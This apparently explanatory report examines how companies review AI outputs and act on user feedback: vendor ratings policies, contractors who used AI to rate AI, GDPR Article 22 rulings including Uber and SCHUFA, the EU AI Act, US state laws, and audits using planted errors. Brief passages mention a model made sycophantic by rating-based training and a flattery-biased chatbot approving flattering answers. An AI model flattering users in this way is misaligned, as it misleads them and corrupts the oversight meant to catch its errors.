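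Every change also needs testing, but 15 of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues studied had no test set and relied on A/B tests, users' reactions and monitoring. In regulated fields, building a test set could take months. In the *AlphaEval* survey, 17 of the 27 companies had little confidence that model updates improved their products, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging them. A team that can't tell whether a change helps has good reason to leave a working product alone.

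The benefits of a fix can also be hard to see. Pan and colleagues found that teams with AI agents for insurance learn about mistakes only later, from financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical insurer makes a change that prevents 20 errors a month among the confident claims that nobody normally checks, saving about $10,000 a month at $500 per error. The cost of the engineer's time would appear in the budget, but nobody would notice the benefit, because staff checking the monthly sample of 200 claims would find an average of 2.2 errors instead of 2.6.

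### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with ratings

The relevant terms for consumers are in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. OpenAI's article also covers businesses, Anthropic has a separate version for them, and Google has a privacy page for organisations that use its Gemini assistant in Gmail, Docs and its other work apps.

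| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers' chats | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on them if the user allows it | May train on them while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Consumers' ratings | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | May train on the whole conversation | If "Keep Activity" is off, feedback still gives Google the last 24 hours of chats, which it may use to improve its models |
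| Business users' chats | Doesn't train on them by default | Doesn't train on them by default | Doesn't train on them without permission |
| Business users' ratings | Customers who build on its models can choose to share feedback; no specific rule for ratings in ChatGPT Enterprise | May train on the conversation, but the customer's administrator can switch ratings off | Doesn't train the models behind these apps on them |

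Consumers who rate an answer can give the company more data than they expect. If someone has opted out of training but clicks thumbs-down on one ChatGPT answer, that click allows OpenAI to train on the whole conversation. The click may still change nothing, because the terms allow the company to use the data but don't require it to.

The effect of a rating given at work depends on the product. An employee's rating of an answer from Claude may contribute to a future model. Ratings of Gemini drafts in Gmail will not, though Google says it uses them to track satisfaction, fix bugs and improve safety features.

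The insurer's app has its own feedback button. If the insurer pays to use another company's model for its assistant, its customers' clicks go to the insurer, and the model's developer sees them only if the insurer passes them on. OpenAI lets businesses like the insurer share feedback and test data, and Anthropic trains on their data if they join its Development Partner Program. Under the 2025 text of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google doesn't use paying customers' prompts or the model's responses to improve its products. An insurer that has chosen not to share data with the developer shouldn't tell customers that their feedback trains the model.

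### When AI does the grading

Even when a company acts on feedback, it may use an AI grader to determine what counts as an improvement. The grader can score thousands of answers overnight, which would take people weeks. But if it replaces everyone who used to read the answers, a customer's complaint may never reach a person. The grader can also miss real improvements, as one did in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments.

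People are not always better than automated graders, though. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. The risk is greatest when nobody compares the grader's scores with the judgment of people who know the subject.

In late 2025, most teams that used AI graders also used human reviewers. Of the 31 people who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on human checks and 52% on AI graders. 39% used both, so about 13%, or four people, used AI graders without human checks. Every interviewed team that used AI graders paired them with human review. In some cases, an expert checked the answers the grader had scored with low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest. These samples are small and a year old, but they show no sign that AI graders had widely replaced people.

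### Contractors who used AI to grade AI

A company may also think people are grading its model when AI is doing it. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media. The contractors summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible answers. Part of their job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but admits some gets through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

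A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for having AI do this kind of work. One of the three contractors Cox spoke to admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Two of the three worked for Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

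Other contractors check the work for signs of AI, such as repeated words, overuse of dashes and very fast completion. They may not use AI-detection software, which their instructions call unreliable, or any AI of their own, including Grammarly. These checks are more likely to catch careless users of AI than careful ones.

If an annotator copies a chatbot's opinion, OpenAI gets a machine's judgment instead of the human one it paid for. A chatbot biased toward flattery could then approve the flattering answers that the annotator was supposed to mark down. The dismissals show that somebody was checking, but nobody has published a count of them or of the ratings involved, so it's impossible to say whether this has affected any model.

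Banning AI doesn't guarantee careful human judgment either. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor who admitted using AI had found no joy in the work, and a bored annotator may be careless even without a chatbot.

### What a company can do without changing the weights

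A company that never retrains its model may still be using its feedback well, because feedback can affect the product without changing the model's weights. Pan and colleagues describe teams in several fields that start with a set of questions and correct answers, collect users' interactions, and add new cases with experts' help. Another team uses each client's feedback to adjust its agent's settings for that client by hand.

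This approach lets the insurer take its corrected documents and test cases to a new model, and it keeps customers' conversations out of a model that other companies use. The product also changes less often, which matters to a hospital or bank that has to check each version before using it. The GPT-4o episode showed that training on ratings can make a model worse, so deciding against it may be the more careful choice.

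A company that doesn't train its model on user feedback isn't necessarily ignoring it, because it may use the feedback in other ways. There is fairly good evidence that many teams don't update their models' weights, but nobody seems to know how many of them also make no other changes in response to feedback. Neither Challapally and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues measured what share of users' corrections led to a change of any kind.

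### What a company should disclose

A company can accurately describe what user feedback does without revealing its code or training methods. It mainly needs to say what the feedback can change, and for whom.

| Common claim | What the company should add |
|---|---|
| "Your feedback helps us improve" | Whether a person reads it, and whether it can change the instructions, the documents, the tests or the model |
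| "Our AI learns from you" | Whether it remembers one user's preferences or changes for everyone, and whether another company supplies the model |
| "Trained with human feedback" | Whether the feedback came from users or paid annotators, and how much of the grading AI did |
| "A person reviews every decision" | Whether the reviewer's corrections affect later cases |

The company should also state next to the rating button how much of the conversation a rating will share and who may train models on it. A link to a long privacy policy is not enough if one click can override a user's earlier choice to opt out.

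Numbers would make the claim more informative. The insurer could write: "We don't train AI models on your reports. A claims handler reads each one and, if the assistant was wrong, we correct its instructions or documents. In October we received 160 reports, found 45 mistakes and made 12 changes." Twelve changes for 45 mistakes may be a good result, because one change can fix a mistake that many people reported. If the insurer only counts the clicks, it should say so or remove the button.

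## What the law requires of human review

Some companies must provide human review whether or not they advertise it. European data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions about people since the 1990s, the EU has added duties specific to AI, and US states are passing their own rules. Most of these laws require reviewers to do more than formally approve a decision, but hardly any require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

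### Article 22 of the GDPR

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It restricts decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples of legal effects. The GDPR's examples of significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Refusing an insurance claim would probably qualify too, because it determines what the insurer owes under a contract.

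A company may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a company can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" on each one. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, quotes their test: human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision".

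The test doesn't set a minimum review time. A claims handler with thirty seconds for each draft may have authority and competence but no chance to use them. Shoosmiths also describes an Austrian ruling that offers more practical guidance. The court counted several controls as signs that decisions were not solely automated: advisers were trained to assess cases independently, staff routinely checked results and kept records, and the people concerned could discuss the outcome and get an independent review.

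The rights in Article 22 apply only to solely automated decisions, so a company that adds a real reviewer before the decision also removes the customer's right under that article to have a person look at it afterwards. The customer is better off if the reviewer is careful, but may be worse off if the reviewer does just enough to satisfy a court.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan because of information from SCHUFA, the applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

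The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument on December 7, 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant had a poor score. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank wouldn't be able to. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law validly allowed such scoring.

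The ruling matters to anyone who buys or sells scores. Suppose the hypothetical insurer buys a fraud score from a vendor, and its handlers refuse nearly every claim that scores above 80. Under the SCHUFA test, relying on the score this heavily could bring the vendor's scoring under Article 22, even if the score is accurate.

In February 2025, Rijo reports, the Court also clarified that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. A company that considers this a trade secret must put that claim to a court or regulator rather than simply refuse to answer.

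### Uber's risk team and Ola's scores

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The best known involved four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber used software with dozens of rules to detect fraud. Uber said that two members of its risk team then made the final decision, and that its protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

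The court applied the test from the guidelines and found that Uber hadn't shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a first warning and then decided whether to close the account. The team worked in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling.

The court held that Uber's decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated and breached Article 22. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation, which made real human intervention plausible. The ruling overturned a lower court's decision that had accepted Uber's reviewers (Fountain Court, 2023).

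The appeal court looked for signs that a person had considered each case, and didn't measure how often the risk team was right. The clearest sign was a conversation with the driver. A company that relies on human review therefore needs records of what its reviewers did, because a written protocol doesn't show that they followed it.

In the Ola case, three drivers wanted their personal data and an explanation of the company's automated decisions, including a "fraud probability score" and how it allocated journeys. WageIndicator reports that the court again required human monitoring to be more than a token act. The court ordered Ola to give the drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

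In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority also fined Uber €824.99 million, one of the largest GDPR fines so far, over incidents between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority found that Uber automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Because the authority found no human involvement, the appeal may not settle how much a reviewer has to do.

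### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people who oversee the system to:

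- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

The Act is stricter about systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, border and asylum work.

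Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, such as hospitals or employers that use a high-risk system. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the deployer must tell people that it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.

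McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is. The Act leaves that choice to deployers, which seems reasonable given how much a hospital differs from a bank. A more serious weakness is that neither article requires deployers to show that their overseers catch errors. An employer could train overseers about automation bias, give them a stop button and still set a target that leaves no time to use it. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), published on Verfassungsblog, the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto criticise the Act for assuming that overseers have "almost superhuman capacities".

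Companies don't have to follow these articles yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to different dates for two groups of systems.

| Duties apply from | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Systems the Act lists by their use, including recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring, education, access to public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance |
| August 2, 2028 | AI in products that already need a safety assessment under EU law, such as lifts and toys |

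The hypothetical insurer's claims assistant would probably fall outside both groups. For private insurance, the AI Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not home insurance claims. The insurer would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. If it used AI to sort job applicants, that system would be on the list.

### The UK after the Data (Use and Access) Act

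The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and has since relaxed the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on February 5, 2026. Companies can now make significant decisions solely by automated means on almost any lawful basis, unless the decisions use sensitive data. They must still tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and ask for human intervention.

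Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. This resembles the old test, but Shoosmiths points out that companies now have much less incentive to involve a person before the decision. A British home insurer that once paid staff to sign refusals could now let the assistant refuse claims alone and offer a human review to customers who object.

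Customers lose little if staff used to sign off decisions without really checking them, and staff gain time for the cases people dispute. But if staff did check them, more errors will reach customers who don't notice or object to them. Computer Weekly reports a harsher view from Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who says government policy and the Act have "decimated people's protections".

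The ICO, the regulator, has long told organisations that reviewers must weigh an AI system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to reject it. Guidance that reflects the new law had not yet appeared by November 13, when the ICO described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO was also gathering evidence on AI agents for a statutory code.

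Companies may need that guidance to recognise when their decisions are solely automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes the ICO's conversations with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it. Thirty conversations can't show how common the mistake is, but they suggest that some employers assume that having a person somewhere in the hiring process means a person is involved in every rejection.

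In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. A handler who sees only the assistant's summary would fail that standard, even with full authority to overrule the assistant. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers must be able to act in the time available.

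The finding by the Joint Committee on Human Rights is a recommendation to the government and doesn't change the law. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee objects that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm.

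### US state laws

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. States are instead adopting rules for particular sectors, such as healthcare, education and criminal justice. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, Khan (2026) sorts these rules into four types, from a bare requirement for human involvement to a ban on using AI for certain tasks.

| What the rule requires | Example | Status in August 2026 |
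|---|---|---|
| Some human involvement | Virginia: AI can't make critical criminal justice decisions without it | Law |
| Power to override | California: workers in critical infrastructure would have "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model | Bill |
| Independent evidence | California: before a decision about a worker, a reviewer would have to gather evidence beyond the algorithm's recommendation | Bill |
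| A task reserved for people | Texas: health insurers can't use algorithms to deny benefits | Law |

Khan describes bills under which a business does not have to disclose its use of AI if a person has reviewed the document, and warns that "even a cursory review can become an escape clause". Such a rule could leave a patient less informed without making the document more accurate.

The third type comes closest to what the research on reviewers supports, because a person who gathers separate evidence can discover that the system is wrong. Lawmakers have found incentives harder to regulate. An earlier version of the infrastructure bill would have banned performance targets that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations, but the later version dropped it. Another California bill would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, which addresses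 the danger that the person nearest the system takes the blame.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only licensed clinicians deny care on medical grounds. It applies when a health plan or insurer uses AI or other software to help decide whether care is medically necessary. The software must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and can't rely solely on data about a group of patients. It may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity.

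The clinician who makes that decision must be competent in the relevant clinical issues and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Regulators can inspect the software, and the insurer must periodically review its performance.

Former Cigna employees described doctors signing 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file. A doctor who did that couldn't meet these requirements. But the law doesn't require insurers to measure how many wrong denials their doctors catch. A regulator would probably need the software's logs to tell whether a doctor read a file or only opened it. In 2026, Washington also passed a law requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit.

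California's privacy regulator has taken an approach closer to Europe's. From January 1, 2027, its rules will give people rights over technology that makes significant decisions about them without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. As under Article 22, a company can avoid some duties by providing real human review, so regulators will have to check whether the review meets these requirements.

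### A false claim about automation

Regulators can also act against false claims under general laws on deception. Presto Automation, a US company, told investors that its voice AI system for drive-through restaurants eliminated the need for people to take orders. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the vast majority of orders had required human intervention. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The regulator ordered it to stop violating securities law but imposed no fine.

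Presto hid its human workers to make the technology look better. A company that advertises careful human review but only collects signatures overstates the human role instead, and it could mislead investors or customers just as badly. The regulator didn't need a law about AI or a standard for good review in the Presto case, because it only had to compare what the company said with how it filled the orders. The claim "A person reviews every decision" would be harder to challenge if someone did click on each one.

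### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they often rely on people to do things that, according to the evidence, they can't do reliably.

Green also objects that such policies can legitimise systems that agencies shouldn't use. Suppose a welfare office wants an algorithm to flag fraud, and critics object that it makes too many mistakes. The office promises that an official will check every flag. That satisfies enough critics for the project to go ahead, but the official accepts nearly every flag, including the wrong ones. The oversight rule has helped introduce a system that the office might otherwise have rejected, and the office can blame the official for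 the mistakes.

This argument is strongest when people accept a system because it includes human review. If the office would have bought the algorithm anyway, a weak check may still be better than none, as long as the official doesn't introduce more errors than they catch.

Green proposes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it, by explaining why it is appropriate for the decision and providing evidence that the planned oversight works. An agency could go ahead only after the public and its representatives had reviewed and approved its case. The AI Act instead lets a deployer start using a compliant system once it has appointed suitable people to oversee it, without first testing whether they can correct it.

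Under Green's approach, the insurer would test its handlers on drafts with known errors before using the assistant on real claims. If they caught too few, the insurer would have to give them more time or better evidence, or keep the assistant out of those decisions. Green's proposal was for governments, though, and a private company has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval.

It would also be hard to apply well. Reviewers may be more alert during a trial than after six months of routine work, and a small council may not be able to afford a good study. The agency would need to compare the new arrangement with its existing one, because an official working without an algorithm may make more mistakes than one who accepts most of its suggestions. Schwemer and Koivisto warn that lawmakers can entrench bad practices just because people carry them out.

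### What a duty to review gives people

Supporters of these laws reply that the laws give someone the power to intervene. Khan reports that unions and labour advocates see human review as a vital protection for workers, and that many of the stronger bills include a right to reject, modify or override the machine's output. A nurse who sees that a recommendation is wrong for a patient can use that right immediately. Without it, the nurse may have to follow the recommendation or risk discipline.

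A legal duty also gives people grounds for appeal. The three Uber drivers won under Article 22 because Uber couldn't show that a person had meaningfully considered their cases. They didn't have to prove that the fraud software was wrong about them, which would have been difficult without Uber's data.

The value of a hearing doesn't depend entirely on the reviewer's accuracy. Crick cites Rebecca Crootof and colleagues (2023), who point out that people in automated systems can have several roles, including correcting errors, justifying decisions and being accountable for them. A driver accused of fraud who can explain an unusual route to a person gets a chance to respond, even if that person is no better than the software at detecting fraud in general.

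The reply is more convincing about appeals than about intervention. A right to override helps only if the reviewer notices the mistake, and Green doubts that reviewers can. But appeals can take a long time. The French drivers first complained in 2020 about incidents dating back to 2018. The fine came in 2026, and it goes to the Dutch state rather than to the drivers who lost income.

Lawmakers could accept both arguments by giving everyone affected by a significant decision the right to a human hearing and requiring evidence before a company counts its reviewers as a safeguard against errors. The Amsterdam court asked Uber for evidence of human review, but only after the drivers had lost their work.

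## Testing a company's claim

The law rarely requires evidence that reviewers catch errors, so anyone who wants it usually has to ask for it or collect it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple but may not work, while testing people in real settings takes a lot of resources. It makes sense to start with easy questions, such as who the reviewers are, because if the company can't answer that, there is no need to measure what share of errors they catch.

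### Five steps and the records to request

1. Ask which promise the company is making. Request the exact wording of the claim and a written description of the process. For decision review, ask what happens to an output if nobody looks at it. For learning from feedback, ask what a correction can change.
2. Identify the reviewers. Request their job descriptions, training records and reporting lines, including those of any outside contractor.
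3. Observe what reviewers see and for how long. Request the log of review times, the number of cases per shift and permission to watch people work.
4. Measure the catch rate. Request the results of the latest test with planted errors, the method for choosing those errors, and the log of overrides with reasons.
5. Follow corrections to their end. Request the original reports, the log of changes to the system, and the results of tests after each change.

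A well-run company should already have many of these records. In its audit guidance *Human review*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, expects companies to log overrides and the reasons for them, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and write a test plan with a target accuracy rate. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, adds in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that job descriptions should explicitly mention the power to override. A buyer should put access to these records in the contract, because a vendor has less reason to provide them after the sale.

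Average review times can mislead. The ICO found that in a single hiring process, a manager may weigh up a successful candidate's answers but reject another with one click because of a low automated score. An auditor should therefore compare the times for approvals and refusals. The log also doesn't show whether a reviewer spent twelve minutes reading the file or left it open during a phone call. The auditor could watch a few reviewers to see whether they open the original documents. Reviewers will probably take more care while being watched, so the auditor should compare those times with the log for earlier weeks.

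### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate is easy to produce, because the software can count every change. But it combines good and bad changes. In the notation of the payoff rule,

override rate = p·c + (1 − p)·f

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the catch rate and f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change.

Suppose the hypothetical insurer's staff change the assistant's drafts on 70 of the 3,500 claims they review, an override rate of 2%. That rate could come from good or poor review. If the assistant made 74 mistakes and staff corrected 70 of them, the review is working very well. If it made 280 mistakes, staff missed at least 210, and the 70 drafts they changed might even have been right.

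A high rate is just as ambiguous, because it may come from careful reviewers, a bad system or people who reject good work. The EDPS says that a system which needs frequent intervention to avoid harm shouldn't be in use. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the rate.

The override rate is more useful when compared with a separate estimate of how often the system is wrong, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests. If 8% of drafts are wrong and staff change only 2%, they caught at most 25% of the wrong drafts. But even an override rate of 8% wouldn't show that the drafts they changed were the wrong ones.

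Differences between reviewers can also be informative. Suppose the insurer assigns claims at random, and two handlers each review several hundred drafts. If one changes 1% and the other changes 6%, the assistant's accuracy can't explain the gap. Someone then has to read the cases to find out which rate is closer to the share of drafts that needed changing.

### An invented test at the insurer

The insurer has handlers spend twelve minutes on each of the 3,500 least certain claims a month, on the assumption that they catch 70% of the errors. To test this, an auditor adds 200 drafts with planted errors to one month's queue. Handlers catch 90 of them, or 45%. The 95% confidence interval is

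0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200)

or about 38% to 52%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap from 70%.

In the same month, handlers change 158 real drafts. A senior colleague examines these changes and finds that 126 corrected an error and 32 made a correct draft wrong. If handlers catch 45% of real errors too, the claims they reviewed contained about 280 errors (126 / 0.45), of which they missed about 154. The interval for the catch rate gives a total of roughly 240 to 330 errors. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the number of real errors handlers catch also varies from month to month.

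If staff had caught 70% of the errors, the same 126 corrections would have meant 180 errors, 54 of them missed. The insurer was therefore missing about 100 more errors a month than it believed, at a cost of $50,000. The review is still worth paying for, because it breaks even on these claims at a catch rate of about 32%. But the insurer can't truthfully say that its staff catch most of the assistant's mistakes.

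This calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. If the planted errors were easier to spot and handlers caught only 30% of the real ones, there were 420 real errors and handlers missed 294. If the planted errors were harder to spot and handlers caught 60% of the real ones, there were 210 real errors and handlers missed 84.

To make the planted errors realistic, the auditor can copy mistakes the assistant has made before, although this leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. The auditor can also check the estimate by giving experts unlimited time to re-examine 300 randomly chosen drafts that handlers approved. If handlers missed 154 errors, the experts should find about 14. If they find 30, the planted errors were probably too easy to spot.

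The insurer must withdraw every planted error before it affects a customer. Handlers approved 110 of them, and each of those could otherwise have led to a wrong letter or payment. The auditor can use copies of old claims with invented names and contact details, and keep a list of these copies that handlers can't see. The software should stop every listed claim once the handler has decided, whatever the decision, and someone should check each day that none has gone out. The insurer should also keep the planted drafts out of any data it uses to train the assistant.

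### Counting false alarms

A test that contains only errors, like Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, can't detect reviewers who reject too much. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, avoids this by including a clean copy of each paper. It also grades the planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant, and puts only four in each altered copy.

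*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) combines catches and false alarms using signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right from wrong from a general readiness to object. The ability is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

where H is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and FA is the share of correct statements the reviewer changes. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who changes right and wrong statements equally often has a d′ of 0.

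Suppose the insurer reprimands its handlers after the test. Their catch rate rises from 45% to 60%, which would look like success to a manager who saw only that figure, but they now spoil 3% of correct drafts instead of 1%. Their d′ goes from 2.2 to 2.1, so they are more suspicious but no better at telling wrong drafts from correct ones. The average gain from a check, before its $8 cost, falls from $13.40 to $10.20.

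### Planted cases in a hospital

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a US hospital over nine months (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the cancers.

Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing that it was a study. On average, they missed 12% of the same cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in their normal work. The false alarm rate was 27% in the session and 20% in normal work, but that difference could be due to chance.

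Evans and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how rare cancer is in ordinary screening. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become less likely to report a doubtful case. The setting also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a vendor's demonstration with many errors and alert staff will probably overstate the share of errors that staff catch in daily work.

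The insurer's test may have this fault too. Its 200 planted errors raised the share of wrong drafts in the queue from 8% to 13%. Spreading them over four months would have kept the share close to 9%.

Evans and colleagues also show how to keep planted cases away from patients. They gave the images fictitious names and numbers and kept the images out of official reports. If a radiologist tried to file a final report of an abnormality, they told the radiologist that the case was a test.

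### Planted threats at airports

Many airports test their baggage screeners continuously. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. Under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, about a third seemed unrealistic. Some showed an object passing through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Such images are probably easier to spot than real threats, so screeners likely catch fewer than 88% of real threats. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners,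 since those who catch more planted images also tend to do better on a separate certification test.

Undercover tests in the United States, where investigators try to carry fake weapons through checkpoints, have produced far worse results. In 2015 ABC News reported, citing officials, that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said that the failure rate in later tests was more than half, and that 80% was "in the ballpark". The official summary by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (2017) confirms weaknesses in staff performance, equipment and procedures, but the figures are classified. These tests cover the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so their results are not directly comparable with the 88% for X-ray images.

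GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report by the US Congress's audit office, offers a fairer comparison. It covers the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening. In 2015 an outside contractor repeated the covert tests that local TSA staff were already running, and screeners did worse on the contractor's version. The TSA concluded that its own results had probably been too good, partly because local airports had trouble keeping their tests secret. A buyer should therefore give more weight to a catch rate measured by outsiders than to one measured by the vendor.

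### Following 50 corrections

To test the insurer's other promise, the auditor picks 50 corrections that customers sent at least three months ago, so that staff have had time to act. The auditor starts from the customers' original messages, because searching the insurer's log would miss any that were never entered there. These results are also invented.

| Stage | Corrections that got this far | What the drop reveals |
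|---|---|---|
| Logged | 50 | No drop, so the button works |
| Read by a person | 22 | Nobody has the time or the duty to read the other 28 |
| Added to the test set | 9 | Some of the other 13 customers may have been mistaken; if no reason is on file, nobody investigated |
| Led to a change | 4 | Staff accepted five more as worth testing, but nobody had the authority or budget to act |
| Confirmed fixed | 3 | One change didn't work, or nobody checked it |

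Only three of the 50 corrections (6%) led to a confirmed fix. That isn't necessarily bad, because customers can be wrong and several may report the same fault. The auditor should have a claims handler judge all 50. If 20 were right and described different faults, the insurer fixed three out of 20. The 28 unread messages are harder to excuse, because nobody could know whether they were right without reading them.

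To confirm a fix, the auditor should ask the current assistant the customer's question several times, because its answers may vary. The auditor should trace the corrections handlers make to drafts in the same way.

Official findings can stall in the same way. Between 2015 and September 2018, TSA inspectors submitted nine weaknesses they had found in covert tests to a process for resolving them. The GAO found that the process, which had no deadlines, had formally resolved none of them, and that in some cases officials took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible.

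A claim to have fixed everything also needs checking. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported testimony by Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, that the department had implemented "all of the recommendations" from a new round of undercover tests. The inspector general said he had received no evidence of this. The department had also restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, so the agency responsible for the fixes couldn't see it.

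### Objections to planted errors

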